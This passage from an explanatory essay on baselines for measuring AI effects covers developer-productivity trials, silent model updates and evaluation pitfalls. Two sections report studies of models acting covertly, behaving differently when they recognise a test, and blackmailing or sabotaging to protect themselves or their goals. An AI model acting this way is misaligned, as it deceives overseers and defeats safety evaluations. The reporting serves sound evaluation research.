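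Abandoning tasks after random assignment biases the comparison in a different way. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers are most likely to abandon long, tedious tasks, the remaining tasks without AI are easier than the tasks with AI, which makes AI look worse than it is even for the work that developers submitted. The forecasts can show whether the abandoned tasks were expected to take longer, but they can't account for difficulties that a developer discovered only after starting.

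METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speed-up. This assumes that the tasks developers refuse to do without AI are the ones where it helps most. There is some reason to doubt this, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. The second trial's data allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem to contain some information about where AI helps, although TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

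TFD also guessed at what the missing work would have added. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled the cases with the largest savings in the data. This gave an overall saving of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect, but the true saving could still be higher. For example, AI saves 90% of the time on a task that takes two hours with it and 20 without, and if developers hold back all such tasks, nothing in the data resembles them. METR's figure of 30% to 50% doesn't rule out a higher saving either, because it is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back.

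### Why the baseline without AI is disappearing

As a tool improves, people lose more by going without it, so fewer agree to do so. The people who still agree, and the tasks they agree to do without it, are increasingly those for which the tool matters least. The same concern applies to the volunteers in the two-week deactivation experiment. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) notes that trials also become more expensive, because researchers have to pay for the extra hours that work without AI takes.

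Even people who agree to work without AI may not provide a clean baseline. In METR's first trial, developers could still use search engines, some of which run on AI, on tasks where AI was forbidden. Becker and colleagues also found AI use in three of 54 recordings of these tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI access affects human performance, and report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that AI's spread into everyday work makes it harder to define a control group and to keep AI out of it.

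People's unaided skills may also change. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI could get worse at working without it. A later trial would then show a larger benefit from AI even if nobody had become faster with it. Asking current users to stop using AI shows what they would lose, which may differ from what they gained when they started.

The mix of tasks changes too. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four changes to a program, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a program change but doesn't speed up the documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task and now makes eight program changes.

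- The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, a gain of 8/6 − 1 = 33%.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 12/8 − 1 = 50%.

The gain in the value of the engineer's work normally lies between the speed-up on the old tasks and the speed-up on the new ones. If value is the square root of documents times program changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41%. With a fivefold speed-up on program changes that originally took five hours each, the figures move further apart, to 67% for the old tasks, 200% for the new ones and 124% for value. The new work then includes many changes that nobody would have thought worth making by hand. A baseline made of old tasks therefore tends to understate the gain, and one made of new tasks tends to overstate it. Developers in the second trial told METR that AI agents had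 changed the kinds of tasks they took on, so the two trials may have measured different mixtures of tasks.

### METR's alternatives and later results

METR's proposals include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These would probably persuade more developers to follow the rules, but a 20-hour task does not fit into a short experiment. METR also proposed assigning each developer to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning individual tasks. This would remove much of the reason to hold tasks back, but more people would refuse to take part because some would have to give up AI completely. The estimate would also be less precise, because it would compare different developers with one another.

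Giving all participants the same task prevents them from choosing their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly gave them one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 8/4.4 ≈ 1.8. Counting only active time addresses the problem of agents working while their user does something else. The design also spared participants from giving up AI, but this means the pilot has no baseline without AI. It measures the gain from a newer model over an older one, on a single task with an easily measured goal.

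Records from before people adopted AI can also provide baselines, without anyone having to stop using it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used a difference-in-differences design to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, drawing on 300 million work events. They found that the tools made coding more productive, but the gain only partly carried through to the software the firms produced. With AI agents, one reason was that colleagues took longer to review the code. Firms choose when to adopt, so parallel trends are not guaranteed, and such comparisons will become harder once almost every firm has adopted.

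Other records begin only after adoption. METR's *Notes* list a study of 5,305 transcripts of its own staff working with the coding agent Claude Code, meant to give an upper bound on the time saved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had LLM judges estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It explains that such figures are upper bounds because, without AI, the engineers would have built less, or something different, rather than the same things by hand.

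Questionnaires are cheap to run, but they replace the missing baseline with people's beliefs about it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, they reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Looking back to March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable at that time. The first trial was under way then, and developers in it felt faster with AI but were slower. METR's own employees, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its employees are more realistic, though they may be overcorrecting.

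METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies a whole company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The baseline is the company's own past, as in an interrupted time series, so METR had to judge separately how much of the acceleration came from AI. It tentatively put that share at about 80%. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

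None of these results replaces the measurement that the second trial was meant to provide. A future trial could at least record what is missing by asking developers to list all their upcoming tasks with forecasts, including the tasks they refuse to submit. The researchers could then report how much of this work the draw covered and how much larger the forecast savings were for the rest.

### Regression to the mean

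The way researchers choose participants can also create a misleading change. Suppose researchers survey many chatbot users, select those with the highest dependence scores, give them an intervention to reduce dependence and measure them again. Each score partly reflects the person's usual level and partly reflects temporary influences, such as a lonely week or a careless answer. People with high scores are more likely to have had their scores raised by temporary influences, which will usually be gone by the next survey, so the group's average score would probably fall even without the intervention.

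The size of the expected fall follows from the correlation *r* between the two surveys. Suppose that nobody receives an intervention and that both surveys have the same average *m* and the same standard deviation *s*. The best straight-line prediction of the second score from the first has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the first score:

slope = *r*·*s*² / *s*² = *r*

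The line passes through the two averages, so someone who scores *m* the first time should score *m* again on average. For a first score of *x*, this gives:

E[second | first = *x*] = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

E[…] is the expected value. The formula is exact when the relationship between the scores is a straight line. If *r* is 1, the scores repeat perfectly and nobody regresses. If *r* is 0, the first score does not help predict the second, so everyone's expected second score is the average.

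In an invented example, the average dependence score is 2.0, the selected users score 4.0 and *r* is 0.6. Even without treatment, their expected score at the second survey is 2.0 + 0.6 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 3.2. If they score 3.0 after the intervention, the before-and-after change is −1.0, but the intervention accounts for only −0.2 of it.

Recruiting heavy users also causes regression to the mean in how much they use an assistant. This week's heaviest users include people facing a deadline or going through a breakup, and many of them will use it less next week whatever the researchers do. The fall is larger when the cut-off is more extreme and when the period used to choose people is shorter.

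Interventions that start when a score crosses a threshold select moments in the same way, with *m* now being the person's own usual level. Suppose an app suggests taking a break after any day with more than two hours of use. Someone who averages 60 minutes a day, with a correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next, uses it for 140 minutes on Monday. Tuesday's expected use is 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 100 minutes, so the suggestion would seem to cut use by 40 minutes even if the user never saw it. The prompts that Leins and colleagues triggered when a simulated student's score had moved carry the same risk, which is another reason to compare their results with the control conversations rather than with the score that triggered them.

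The same caution applies to picking out a study's most striking result. In METR's first trial, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. A second developer later corrected a mistake in their records, which showed that they also had more than 50 hours. Including this developer's tasks reduced the speedup that Becker and colleagues had reported to roughly zero. For the second trial, TFD used a safer method, a statistical model that pulls each developer's estimated effect towards the average, much as the formula does, so the largest estimate, a saving of 25%, had already been reduced to allow for luck.

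The most reliable remedy is to choose people by their scores and then randomly assign only some of them to the intervention. Both groups regress by the same amount on average, so the difference between them estimates the effect. For example, the app could show the break reminder on a random half of the occasions when someone passes two hours. Comparing heavy users with ordinary ones does not work, because ordinary users' usage was not temporarily high and so would not fall in the same way without the reminder.

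When researchers can't assign participants at random, they can use one survey to choose participants and a second survey, also before the intervention, to measure the baseline. In the invented case, the baseline would be about 3.2 instead of 4.0, and a later score of 3.0 would show a drop of 0.2. This works fully only if the temporary part of the first score has faded by the second survey. If a lonely spell lasts for months, scores will keep falling after the baseline.

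Averaging several surveys before choosing users also helps, because temporary highs and lows partly cancel out. If the temporary parts are independent, the slope for predicting the next score from the average of *k* surveys is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With four surveys and *r* = 0.6, the slope rises to 0.86. Users who average 4.0 over the four surveys should score about 3.7 on the next one without treatment, so the false improvement shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.3.

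## Changes in the assistant, in users' expectations and in the measurements

Even if a study keeps the same participants and tasks, its baseline and follow-up may not be comparable. In between, the supplier may change the assistant, users may come to expect more of it, or the measurements may come to reflect something different.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its first edition reported that GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. When the paper came out in July 2023, many people took it as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

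All 500 numbers in Chen and colleagues' original test were prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* A model would therefore have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a later edition, and its published counts give the accuracy for each kind.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
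|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability *q*. If a share *π* of the numbers are prime, then:

accuracy = *πq* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *q*)

If the test contains only primes, *π* is 1 and the accuracy is *q*, so the test measures how often the model says "prime". If it contains equal numbers of primes and composites, the accuracy is 50% whatever *q* is. The June version's accuracy of 51.1% is therefore about what guessing would give. That version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite.

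The March version did better than guessing, but perhaps only on numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, and about 95% have a factor below 30. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested composites with no factor below 30, the March version almost always answered "prime". It listed the possible divisors, then gave an answer without testing them.

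Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a prompt. The behaviour had changed. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. This was a problem for anyone whose software depended on those steps, but the fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% came mostly from a change in the model's default answer.

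### Updates behind an unchanged name

OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions with their dates and offered both, so Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing different models. Providers can also change what they serve without changing its name.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies make models available to other software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. Before a model produces a token, it gives each candidate a probability, and some providers report the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody changes the model, so Chauvin and colleagues averaged 24 consecutive readings for each token and compared the result with the average of the next 24:

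*S* = average over tokens of | earlier average − later average |

They recorded a suspected change when *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They found 37, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a three-month study has a 19% chance of encountering at least one (1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.25)). The risk depends on the provider. It would be 42% at Fireworks, which had 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes.

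Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers can keep such a model fixed by running it on their own machines, but they cannot be sure it stays the same if they rent it from a host. Nebius, one of the hosts, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly and would not give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Finding a change also does not explain a shift in an assistant's behaviour, as *You've Changed* (2025) notes about a similar detector, though it gives developers a place to start looking.

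Some measures of an assistant's behavior can change while others stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same questions to one fixed version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and again in August. The effect of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, and the model began refusing two veterinary questions. The effect of reversing the verb in the question was −0.273 both times, so a researcher who checked only that effect would have concluded that the model was unchanged.

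Changes in the assistant can also be very large. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025 and compared it with the original mid-August results of SpiralBench, a test of chatbots' behaviour in long conversations. Under the same API name, the model had gone from showing roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones to roughly the reverse. Results for ChatGPT-4o were about the same both times, so a difference between the two teams' procedures is a less likely explanation.

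### Three changes to Claude Code in seven weeks

A company can change an assistant without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the product. The underlying models that other software used through the API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
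| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Suppose a software team had recorded a baseline from 27 March to 6 April, adopted new instructions for the agent on 10 April and measured again from 11 to 15 April. Anthropic undid two harmful changes between those periods, so the team's results could have improved even if the instructions were useless. The team could not have detected this by checking the model's name. Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing complaints about the problems from ordinary variation in feedback, and it did not reproduce the problems in its own tests.

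The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can affect results as much as the choice of model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. The trained model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering, and to 42% when reasoning was switched off. A study that switched reasoning off between baseline and follow-up would therefore record a large rise in harmful answers without any new training. If reasoning stayed on throughout, the study would miss most of the damage done by the training.

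### How much an unchanged model varies

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so researchers need to know how much two baselines of the same model would differ. Kaplan calls comparing two such baselines a null test. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and on questions about self-interest the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

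Chen and colleagues used a similar check for an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions differently in June than in March. When they gave each version the survey twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

Two runs on the same day may still make scores look more stable than they are. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items day after day in the weeks before the American midterm elections. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on one day. The election period may have increased this drift, but Kaplan also found differences of up to about three points when the same unmodified model ran on different server instances. A null test should therefore span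 about as much time as the comparison it is used to judge.

### A stop-smoking chatbot before and after ChatGPT

An unchanged assistant can get different ratings if people expect more than before. MIBot is a chatbot that encourages smokers to decide to quit. It asks them scripted questions, such as what they like most about smoking, and a language model writes a short reflection on each answer. Its developers ran a study on 18 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the release, they worried that results from any later version of MIBot would not be comparable.

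Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, tested this by repeating the study in May 2023 with exactly the same MIBot. They recruited new participants through the same website, and 64% of them had already used ChatGPT.

| Measure | November 2022 (143 people) | May 2023 (129 people) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.001 |
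| Perceived empathy (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Gain in confidence about quitting, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Gain in importance of quitting, on the same scale | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

If the developers had released an improved MIBot in May that raised satisfaction by 0.08, it would have scored 0.74, the same as the old version scored in November. They would have concluded that the improvements had failed. Randomly assigning people in May to the old or new version would have shown the full gain.

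Zhu, Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT changed how people interact with MIBot. The drop in satisfaction is fairly clear, but its cause is uncertain. The May participants were on average three and a half years older than those in November, and fewer of them had tried to quit in the previous week (36% compared with 48%). If experience of ChatGPT had lowered satisfaction, people who knew it well should have been less satisfied than people who did not. They were slightly less satisfied, but the correlation was weak (−0.17) and the researchers treat it as not significant. They suggest that expectations may have risen for everyone, including people who had only heard about the new chatbots. That is possible, but the drop could also be due to differences between the two samples, and these data are not enough to tell.

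The gains in confidence and importance did not differ significantly, but the samples are too small to establish that they remain comparable over time. By a rough calculation, the change in the confidence gain has a 95% interval from −0.78 to +0.26 points, so MIBot could have lost most of its original benefit of 0.86 points or become somewhat more effective.

### Scoring old and new transcripts with one judge

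A company that has kept its conversations, not just the scores, can remove the effect of an updated LLM judge by scoring both periods with the same version. In the earlier hypothetical example where only the judge changed, the new version would give 20% for both weeks and the old version 30%, so the apparent improvement disappears with either version.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after. A simple model shows how far this is true. Let *p* be the true rate of a behaviour, *s* the share of real cases that the judge catches and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly counts:

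measured rate = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

With one judge for both periods, the measured change is:

(*s* − *f*) × (*p* after − *p* before)

The measured change has the right direction whenever *s* is larger than *f*, but it is smaller than the true change. If a judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly counts 10% of the rest, a true fall from 30% to 20% appears as a fall from 31% to 24%. The formula assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same, which using the same judge in both periods does not guarantee. If a new prompt leads the assistant to agree more tactfully, the judge may miss more cases than before. Kaplan makes an exception for changes of a kind that the judge misses. People can look for these by labeling a sample of conversations from each period by hand.

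A second judge also helps. Kaplan's main judge sorted answers into categories, and another model then rated the stored answers from 1 to 7, in case the categories had missed a partial change. Random error in the judge was a smaller problem. When the main judge scored 600 answers again, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Most of the noise came from the models under test, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

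Rescoring can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's programs to an online checker, which accepted 52% of the programs from the March version and 10% of those from the June version. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After the researchers removed the extra text from the stored answers, the checker accepted 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs.

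Results can change even when the name of the model used as a judge stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to the scores they receive. In May 2026, its measure of coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but identical zeros could also come from a fault elsewhere, such as software that no longer reads the evaluator's replies correctly. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in this version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025, but their finding does not cover 2026. Rescoring the stored May outputs in June would have helped to separate these explanations.

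### When answering the questions changes people

MIBot's participants rated their readiness to quit smoking before the conversation, just after it and a week later. Being asked how important it is to stop might make someone think about stopping. Every participant answered these questions, so the study cannot show how much of the 0.86-point gain in confidence came from the chatbot rather than the survey. Comparing them with a control group that answered the same questions would remove the survey's own effect. But the first survey might also make people more receptive to the chatbot, in which case the result would apply only to people who had taken the survey.

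The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a four-group design in 1949 to deal with this, and Campbell and Stanley recommended it. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the first survey or not, and to receive the intervention or not. Everyone answers the final survey. The scores here are invented and use the same scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | First survey | Chatbot | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
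| A | yes | yes | 5.9 |
| B | yes | no | 4.9 |
| C | no | yes | 5.1 |
| D | no | no | 4.5 |

- The first survey alone raises confidence by B − D = 0.4 points.
- The chatbot raises it by C − D = 0.6 points among people who skipped the first survey.
- It raises it by A − B = 1.0 points among people who took the survey.
- The survey therefore adds (A − B) − (C − D) = 0.4 points to the chatbot's effect.

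If group A also started at 4.5, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 1.4 points to the chatbot. The 0.6 points are the best guide to the chatbot's effect on the public, who will not fill in a questionnaire first.

The design needs many participants. The last quantity combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison between two halves. Confidence scores in the MIBot study had a standard deviation of about 2.7, so researchers would need around 5,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.4 points. This helps to explain why they rarely use the design. When the subject is an assistant, they can avoid the problem more easily by asking the questions in a copy of the session and then discarding it, as Ding and colleagues did.

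### Models that recognise a test

A fresh copy of an assistant has no memory of an earlier test, but it may still recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, on *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI then trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting.

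| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The covert-action tests covered more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. After training, however, the models more often recognised that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected the results, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The training could therefore lower the measured rate by changing how a model behaves, how often it recognises a test, or both.

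If *a* is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, the measured rate is:

*a* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the runs in which it recognises the test and in 15% of the runs in which it does not. If recognition rises from 20% to 80% of runs, the measured rate falls from 12.4% to 4.6%, even though the model acts the same as before when it believes the situation is real.

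Greater recognition of tests is unlikely to explain OpenAI's whole result. Even if o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, the share of runs in which it failed to recognise one would have had to fall by about 97% to bring the rate of covert behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. The training probably reduced covert behaviour too. The improvement in realistic conversations was smaller, at a little over half, which would fit a combination of the two effects, but OpenAI cautions that it measured those conversations differently.

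Excluding the runs in which a model mentions being tested would not make the results before and after training comparable, because the training changed which runs those are. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing the model's reasoning to control whether it recognizes the test, but only where the model writes that recognition down. OpenAI also found that recognition rose during ordinary capabilities training. A newer model might therefore score better than its predecessor on a safety test even if no one tried to make it safer. A baseline from the older model cannot reveal this form of natural progression.

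The effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested seems to vary. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output mentions being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, two judges rated how much each question looked like a test, and answers to the most test-like questions had shifted at least as much as answers to the others. This is reassuring about that set of questions, though Kaplan does not rule out that recognition had an influence.

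### Training that improves only the test it resembles

A model can also do better on a test without recognising it, because its training has covered that kind of situation and little else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published these scenarios, so the training data could not have included them.

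Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on a test made up of dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When they replaced the responses with ones that discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation, so a before-and-after comparison on the test alone would make the training look more successful than it was.

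The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These looked much less like the test and contained about a tenth as much text as the first training set. Both kinds of training improved the test score by the same amount, so that score could not distinguish them, but the model trained on the conversations did better on an older version of the audit.

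The difference also appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. A company therefore needs baseline scores on some tests that do not resemble its training to know what the training has done.

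According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. If the baseline rate of blackmail is zero, the test cannot show further improvement. A measured rate of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a model that never misbehaves in 300 runs could still do so about 1% of the time.

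## Interventions introduced in the middle of a study

People who use an AI agent in a real business want to measure its performance, but they also want it to perform well, so they usually fix problems as they appear. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), for example, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase and did much better in the second, but so much changed in between that the improvement is hard to explain.

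### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. In early 2025 the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its customers were Anthropic employees. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

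Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. According to Anthropic, the shop's steepest loss came from buying many of these cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. When one employee questioned a 25% employee discount in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Someone who checked the morning after the announcement would have recorded the change as a success.

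By the second phase, at least eight things were different.

| Change | How it could have raised profits |
|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 | Better decisions of every kind |
| New instructions, including a procedure for checking prices and delivery times | Higher prices and more realistic promises |
| New tools, such as customer records, payment links and a display of what each item had cost | Fewer sales below cost |
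| A supervising agent called Seymour Cash | Fewer discounts |
| A separate agent, Clothius, for T-shirts and other merchandise | New products, and less for Claudius to do |
| A laser etching machine | Cheaper engraving on tungsten cubes |
| A second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London | More customers |
| Customers who had grown tired of pressing for deals | Fewer requests for discounts |

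Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Comparing the phases gives, at best, the combined effect of everything in the table and anything else that happened in the meantime. The boundary between the phases is also unclear, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup and notes that there was no "completely clean demarcation" between them.

Some narrower claims are safer. Sales records for each product show that many of Clothius's items made a decent profit, although customers might otherwise have spent some of that money on snacks. Anthropic reports that selling tungsten cubes at a profit became much easier once Andon Labs could engrave them itself. This is credible because the engraving machine replaced a specific cost.

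Anthropic counts the checking procedure among its most effective changes. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, as one would expect if Claudius followed the procedure. But the new research tools helped with the same checks, and the models were also newer, so nobody can say how much the procedure would have achieved by itself.

The new sites also make it hard to tell why bad weeks are rare, because the published profits combine all the locations. Suppose each machine earns $50 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the machines' results are independent and normally distributed. One machine would lose money in 31% of weeks, but four machines together would lose money in only 16%, so losing weeks would become about half as common even if the agent ran each machine no better than before.

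### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic introduced a supervisor, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Afterwards the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. If only these two outcomes had been recorded, the supervisor would have appeared successful.

But Seymour Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved nearly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and rejected more than 100. Customers who could no longer get a discount may have got a refund or store credit instead. When an intervention reduces one behaviour but another replaces it, a baseline that covers only the first will exaggerate the benefit.

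Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be the weekly cost of discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits before the supervisor arrived. If the average cost of each kind of concession stayed the same, then:

change in weekly cost = −0.8*D* − 0.5*G* + 2*R* + *C*

Whether the supervisor saved money depends on the starting amounts. The percentage changes are identical in these two invented shops:

| Weekly cost | First shop, before | First shop, after | Second shop, before | Second shop, after |
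|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $100 | $20 | $50 | $10 |
| Free items | $40 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| Refunds | $20 | $60 | $50 | $150 |
| Store credits | $20 | $40 | $30 | $60 |
| Total | $180 | $140 | $150 | $230 |

Anthropic suspects that its shop started making money in spite of Seymour Cash. That may be right, since a refund gives up the whole price and a discount usually only part of it. However, a shop that sells more will also have more refunds, so refunds per sale would be a better measure than the total number of refunds.

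The same problem arises when the intervention is meant to increase something. *Generative AI for Analysts*, a 2025 study of the financial data platform FactSet, found that analysts responded to earnings news more quickly after FactSet added AI. Measuring only speed would have missed that their reports also set off less trading, by about 21% of the average amount, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

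### A newsroom and a robot dog

Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters had not spent months haggling with Claudius, so their test was a chance to rule out gentler customers as an explanation for the improvement. But the overall result does not separate the two setups. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks, and Futurism's *King Claudius* describes both Claudius and Seymour Cash operating there. If most of the loss came under the newer setup, gentler customers probably accounted for much of the improvement in San Francisco.

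Even separate totals would be hard to compare if the reporters tried one setup after the other, because they would use tricks from the first on the second. Anthropic could have avoided this by running two shops at once and randomly assigning each reporter to one.

A second Anthropic project held more of its conditions constant. In August 2025 the company randomly assigned employees to two teams, one with Claude Opus 4.1 and one without Claude, and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave some of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The table shows the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

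| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| People working with the model | 181 minutes | not tested |
| The model alone | could not connect to the robot | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The team without Claude took 361 minutes. Opus 4.7 working alone was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but the two differed in both the model used and whether people were involved. Nobody knows how long a team would take with Opus 4.7. The team might be slower than the model alone if people stop to discuss each step.

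The bottom row is better evidence of what the newer model added, because neither model had human teammates. Opus 4.1 got stuck connecting to the robot when Anthropic tried it alone before the original experiment. Ilie and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 three times, with fairly consistent results. Each human condition had only one team, so differences between the people on them could account for much of the twofold difference between the teams, but could hardly account for a nineteenfold one.

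Ilie and colleagues also dropped the tasks that needed a physical controller, and they left out a more advanced model because differences in how Anthropic served it would have made the comparison unfair. On the remaining tasks, the change is much easier to interpret than the shop's. Performance on the final task did not improve in the same way, as Opus 4.7, like the original teams, failed to make the robot fetch the ball by itself.

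### Changes made because things are going badly

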